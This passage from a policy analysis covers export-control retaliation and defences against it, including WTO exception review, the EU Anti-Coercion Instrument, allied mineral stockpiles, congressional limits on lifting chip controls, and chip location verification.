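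If China banned gallium exports the next day, the ban would count as a response. The experts would report within 45 days, the United States could raise tariffs, and China's other controls would lose their protection. The "loss" would be hard to measure, however. Arbitrators usually count the value of lost trade, and the gallium trade is worth so little compared with the output that depends on it that a penalty on that scale would deter nobody. If the experts counted the wider damage instead, the estimates would differ as widely as those for a gallium ban and a neodymium shortage. Even then, 45 days would be too long for a carmaker that runs out of magnets within weeks.

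China would also ask to add gallium and rare earths to the Annex, and the request would be hard to refuse. China could then lawfully restrict them six months after any American measure. The clause would give the United States six months to stockpile these materials, which is useful but far from full protection.

Now suppose Patria puts a 40% tariff on imported AI servers and cites the risk of hidden back doors. The clause does not cover imports, so Patria has to rely on Article XXI. It would be cleverer for Patria to ban all exports of its best chips, which would make them cheaper for its own AI companies, much as China's rare earth quotas helped Chinese manufacturers. The chips are listed and the notice is complete, so the outcome would depend on whether foreign buyers pose more risk than local ones.

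The test of fit proposed by Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues would help here. If Patria's notice names a hostile neighbour's army as the danger, the experts can ask how banning sales to hospitals in friendly countries with strict controls of their own guards against that army, and whether Patria checks its domestic buyers at all. They would probably catch this pretext, but they might miss it if Patria exempted two or three allies and ran a few token checks at home. Because every real export control favours domestic buyers to some degree, paragraph 2 will sometimes allow a pretext or reject a genuine security rule.

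### What could work without an appeals body

Tribunal review is still possible among members of the MPIA, or between governments that agree to arbitration beforehand. A list or waiver needs a tribunal less, because governments that have agreed to a permission have little reason to sue over it. Rebalancing works best without a functioning Appellate Body, because the injured country acts for itself and needs an arbitrator only to settle the amount, and the two sides can appoint that arbitrator themselves. Removing jurisdiction would also still work, but a government that loses a case can already get nearly the same result by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The model clause would work in principle because the experts' findings take effect without a vote. But the United States and China have no trade agreement outside the WTO under which to withdraw tariff concessions,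 so each would also have to promise not to challenge those withdrawals at the WTO.

Most governments would accept review on stated criteria. Kho and colleagues describe the United States as standing "largely alone" in treating the exception as wholly self-judging. *EU Submission on WTO Reform* calls for enforceable dispute settlement in place of unilateral action. Smaller countries have even more reason to want it, since they gain little from a right to raise tariffs on goods they need.

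The United States would accept removing jurisdiction, and under Biden it also offered rebalancing. It might tolerate experts who cannot judge whether a measure is necessary, though USTR ruled out even that in its March 2026 paper. In the same paper, USTR calls for members to be able to "more easily adjust their tariffs" against countries with large surpluses, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise not to impose duties in response to a lawful Chinese control.

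China might welcome a list that it helped to write, because the list would protect Chinese controls too. But the promise not to retaliate would require China to give up its best means of resisting chip controls that it considers illegitimate. China would need a large concession in exchange, perhaps a limit on how far the thresholds could fall.

These designs are unlikely to start at the WTO. The Centre for European Reform (2026) observes that export restrictions and the overlap of trade with security "barely featured" in the Yaoundé discussions. A small group such as the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could sign a clause like this much sooner. The minerals that Washington fears losing come from China, but Canada's counter-duties show that such a promise would also be useful between allies.

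## Protection that does not depend on a tribunal

When no court can stop retaliation, a government can still try to limit its own losses (L in the model of two governments), raise the cost to the retaliator (c), or convince the retaliator that it will not give in (p). The European Union has a law designed to raise the cost to the retaliator but has never used it.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

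The EU began discussing such a law after the first Trump administration put tariffs on European steel and aluminium. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, the immediate reason for it was China's treatment of Lithuania in 2021. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* took effect in December 2023. It covers any trade or investment measure, or threat of one, by which a foreign government tries to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. An "action or omission" is enough, so the regulation can cover customs officers who stop clearing goods as well as published tariffs. China's block on Nexperia's exports would probably have qualified if China's purpose was to make the Dutch government withdraw its order.

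The procedure has five steps:

1. The European Commission examines the measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where member governments vote, to confirm the finding. This takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population. The Council should normally decide within ten weeks.
3. The Commission asks the foreign government to stop and offers negotiations, mediation or international adjudication. It normally has up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are justified.
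4. The Commission puts countermeasures to a committee of member states. If there is no qualified majority for or against them, it may not adopt them, but it can go to an appeal committee and proceed there unless a qualified majority objects.
5. The countermeasures normally start within three months, which gives the foreign government a last chance to stop.

If every step took the full time allowed, the EU would act after about 15 months. It can move faster, but the Dutch minister suspended the Nexperia order after seven weeks. At that point, the Commission's examination alone could still have had more than two months left.

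The countermeasures can be in almost any sector and include tariffs, export bans, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on investment, banking and intellectual property rights. They may not exceed the injury to the EU, but injury includes economic damage to European companies. This is broader than the lost trade WTO arbitrators usually count, because it would cover the lost output of a car factory that closed for lack of magnets.

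The EU may break its international obligations in response to another country's measure only to the extent that the measure is unlawful. If Article XXI covered a Chinese mineral ban, the EU would have to respond lawfully, for example by excluding Chinese bidders from public contracts, which it can do because China has not joined the WTO's procurement agreement. A valid exception would therefore protect China from part of the European response. But a ruling on the exception would take years, so the EU would at first have to decide for itself whether China had broken the rules, even though WTO members have promised not to make such decisions on their own.

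The voting rules help explain why the instrument remains unused. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* counts 27 public episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. No episode directly affected more than seven states, and 12 states do not appear in the count. The victims therefore could not have triggered the law by themselves, but the count does not show whether other members would have helped. It also begins more than seven years before the law took effect.

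A better test came in January 2026, when President Trump threatened eight European countries with additional 10% tariffs in the dispute over Greenland. Officials in Brussels discussed using the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat first, and it is unclear whether their discussions influenced him. In November, *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) still described agreement among member states as the main obstacle.

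The Observatory's paper proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control of the response. The Commission would also have to open an examination when published indicators were met. This would get cases started, and a finding alone imposes no costs. But if governments then refused to act on a finding, they would show China how divided they were.

On 9 December 2026 the Commission announced further proposals to protect European industry and secure critical supplies, as reported in ABC News' *EU rolls out economic defenses aimed at China in all but name* (2026). These include a "kill switch" to defend the EU market and a tool to diversify supplies, according to Euronews' *What's in the EU's new China trade package* (2026). Zurstrassen and Schaupp had warned that new instruments might not be ready until well into 2027.

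A government that can retaliate against trade restrictions can still lose more than its target by doing so. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026) combines a model of world trade with a simple game. China decides whether to restrict exports of high-tech equipment to the EU, and the EU either gives in or imposes the same restriction on China. If the EU does neither, mild or moderate restrictions cost China more income than they cost the EU. But if the EU responds in kind, it loses more than China at every level of restriction. The model treats all high-tech equipment as one sector, so it cannot show what happens when a factory lacks a single part. The result still suggests that the EU should restrict goods that China would struggle to replace rather than simply copy China's restrictions.

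### Help from allies

Wolf recommends coordinating countermeasures with allies, which would further raise the cost to the retaliator. But in the same model, the EU's allies gain slightly when the EU and China restrict each other's trade, presumably because they pick up some of the lost business. An ally that joined the countermeasures would give up that gain and could face retaliation too.

In 2022 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, proposed an "Economic Article 5". Its signatories would respond together to economic coercion of any one of them, as NATO members have pledged to do after an armed attack. In *Economic Security in North America*, their comments to USTR on the USMCA review, Kilcrease and Gertz warn that such a promise could backfire if China tested it and the partners did not act. They also doubt that Canada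 and Mexico would believe an American promise against coercion while the United States was pressuring both with tariffs.

One proposal is an Economic Security Committee of trade, security and intelligence officials. Its tasks would include "coordinating joint responses" when another country retaliates against a member for keeping its economic security commitments. If a member failed to set up an export control system at all, the others could suspend obligations towards it, including preferential tariffs. In a dispute over a particular licence, the others could only ask for talks and an unclassified explanation.

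The model text does not penalise a country for refusing to join a response to retaliation. Mexico could therefore adopt a control, lose Chinese supplies and get only a meeting from the committee. Kilcrease and Gertz believe that Canada and Mexico would make far-reaching commitments, but that both countries fear being isolated if Washington softened its policy towards China. The American concessions of late 2025 make that fear reasonable.

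The newest allied agreement on AI supply chains also seems to lack a mutual defence commitment. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which are essential to making advanced chips, are not among them.

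The partners agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they will set up five working groups and that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) says a proposed $250 million fund has raised questions about who will pay and who will monitor the commitments. None of these reported terms obliges Japan, for example, to share minerals with South Korea or retaliate on its behalf. The working groups could plan such help, but each government would still decide whether to give it.

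Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep critical chipmaking equipment from China. A partner that agrees to these wider controls will take on some of the risk of retaliation and will reasonably ask what it gets in return.

Countries may find it easier to promise to share supplies than to retaliate together. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. Its members must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and they have released these stocks together in several crises. A similar pool of gallium or magnet materials would reduce each member's loss without requiring any of them to start a trade war.

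### Stockpiles and new suppliers

Stockpiling gallium would be cheap. American manufacturers use roughly 20 tonnes a year. Even at $2,000 a kilogram, several times the price before China's controls, a year's supply would cost $40 million. That is little more than 1% of the US Geological Survey's estimate of the damage from a full gallium and germanium ban. Buying that much would be harder, because even during the truce Chinese officials could refuse a licence for an unusually large order.

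New gallium suppliers can start fairly quickly because gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. A company can add a recovery unit to an existing refinery instead of opening a mine. In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to back a plant, with Japanese partners, at Alcoa's refinery in Wagerup, Western Australia. It would produce up to a tenth of the world's gallium, and the partners hoped to start in 2026. Metlen, a Greek company, announced in January 2025 that it would produce 50 tonnes a year by 2028, as part of a €295.5 million investment that also covers bauxite and alumina. If the companies keep to these schedules, lead times will be one to three years.

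Rare earths take longer, partly because after mining, other plants have to separate the elements, turn them into metal and alloy, and make magnets to each customer's design. A government that stores rare earth oxide but has no magnet factory cannot help a carmaker that is running out of motors. Finished magnets would help immediately, but a stockpile would need many different kinds.

The American government's agreement with MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare earth mine, gives an idea of the cost. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million and to guarantee the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. If the company produced 6,000 tonnes a year and the market price stayed at $60 a kilogram, the guarantee would cost $300 million a year. The company already had a working mine, but it did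 not plan to open its new magnet factory until 2028.

A guaranteed price protects new suppliers from a sudden fall in prices. Molycorp, which previously ran the same mine, expanded it when rare earths were scarce and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. Japan supported its supplier for longer. In 2011, after China cut off shipments during a dispute over islands, a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian producer. Japan took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

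The EU's planned diversification tool would use trade rules to encourage buyers to change suppliers. Zurstrassen and Schaupp suggest that it could apply to any country that supplies too large a share of a sensitive product, with the product defined narrowly enough to leave other suppliers unaffected. Wolf warns against moving too fast because companies that switch to untested suppliers may become more vulnerable during the change.

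The Commission is also developing a "solidarity instrument" to support companies that diversify and cushion them against retaliation. It would need funding while member states are arguing over the next EU budget, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026). Compensation would spread the loss across the EU without reducing it, but a government would be under less pressure to give in if its carmakers expected help.

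Governments also have to decide how much to reveal about their reserves. Wolf recommends that the EU disclose how much economic pressure it can withstand, to reduce the risk of miscalculation. That is good advice for a government with two years' supply, but a government with six weeks' supply would be showing its rival how long to keep up the pressure.

### Putting controls beyond bargaining

A legislature can bar the executive from bargaining away an export control. If the U.S. president could not lift controls on chips, China would have less to gain by withholding minerals, although it might still hope to influence Congress or weaken American industry.

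Congress tried to do this in the case of ZTE. In April 2018, the United States barred its companies from supplying ZTE because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The ban nearly destroyed the company. President Trump, who was negotiating with President Xi over trade, then had the ban replaced with a $1 billion fine and new management. The Senate passed a bill that would have restored the ban, but the final law left that provision out.

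Congress succeeded the following year with Huawei, which Trump had suggested might form part of a trade deal. It barred the Commerce Department from removing Huawei from the Entity List until the department certified that Huawei had resolved the charges behind its listing and that certain other security conditions had been met. But the law protected only the listing. The department could still license sales to Huawei, and approved many, so the government could still offer licenses in a trade deal.

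Another approach is to let Congress review concessions before they take effect. Under a 2017 law, the president must notify Congress before significantly easing sanctions on Russia, and Congress normally has 30 days to object. In January 2019, the House voted 362 to 53 against the Treasury's decision to lift sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal. In the Senate, 57 members supported a similar resolution, three fewer than needed to proceed, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Trump could have vetoed the resolution even if it had passed.

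The AI OVERWATCH Act would introduce a similar review for sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but it then still needed to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would go further by requiring the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most powerful chips for 30 months. That same month, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

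Automatic refusal would make the commitment more credible, but it would weaken the legal defence because officials could no longer approve civilian buyers such as hospitals. A presidential declaration would keep that flexibility, but the president could withdraw it as easily as he made it.

### The case for keeping controls tradeable

Governments cannot bargain with an export control that nobody can lift. If Congress had made the 2025 restrictions on chip-design software permanent, American carmakers might have waited longer for Chinese magnets. Controls also become outdated, and a fixed limit on chip performance could soon block sales of chips with little military value.

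Congress could protect a few controls, such as those on the newest chips and the machines that make them, and leave the rest open to negotiation. But this would show China which controls to pressure the United States over. It would also weaken the American defence of those remaining controls under Article XXI, much as the charge on H200 sales does.

Countermeasures risk escalation. Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade "kill-switch"* (2026) reports that China threatened to retaliate while the Commission was still considering the measure. Wolf describes a "coercion trap", in which two governments misjudge each other's determination. If a government has backed down before, others may not believe its next threat, and it may carry out that threat to restore its credibility even if doing so is very damaging. Wolf cites research suggesting that governments make more extreme demands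 when there is no neutral body to settle disputes. If so, the loss of the WTO's Appellate Body has made countermeasures more dangerous as well as more necessary.

The EU's instrument reduces this risk somewhat. The Commission must suspend countermeasures if the other country suspends its coercion, so China would know what it had to do to end them.

### Checking who uses the chips

Governments could also restrict less trade, which would give other countries less reason to retaliate. The American controls cover many civilian buyers because officials cannot easily tell where chips go or who uses them. With better checks, more of those buyers could keep getting chips, and the remaining restrictions would be easier to defend as controls on military supply.

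One method measures how far a chip is from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler cannot make the chip seem closer without stealing the key, because delaying the answer only makes it seem farther away.

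The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification. Nvidia has since developed optional software that estimates where its chips are. Customs checks matter too. Bureaucracy Times reports that the Pax Silica plans include a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia while every chip stays where it should. To show who is using the chips, the data centre would have to verify its customers and record how much computing power each one uses. A licence could then let a Chinese drug company rent chips on condition that an auditor could inspect those records. The company could still lie about its work or split it among several data centres, so regulators would need to compare records across providers.

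China may not welcome such checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American proposals for location tracking. Inspections of buyers have sometimes worked better. The US Commerce Department's Unverified List restricts trade with buyers whose use of American goods officials have been unable to check. In August 2023 the department removed 27 Chinese organisations from the list after completing the checks with the Chinese government's cooperation. China's new licensing rules for gallium and germanium had taken effect earlier that month, so the two governments could cooperate on inspections even while restricting each other's supplies.
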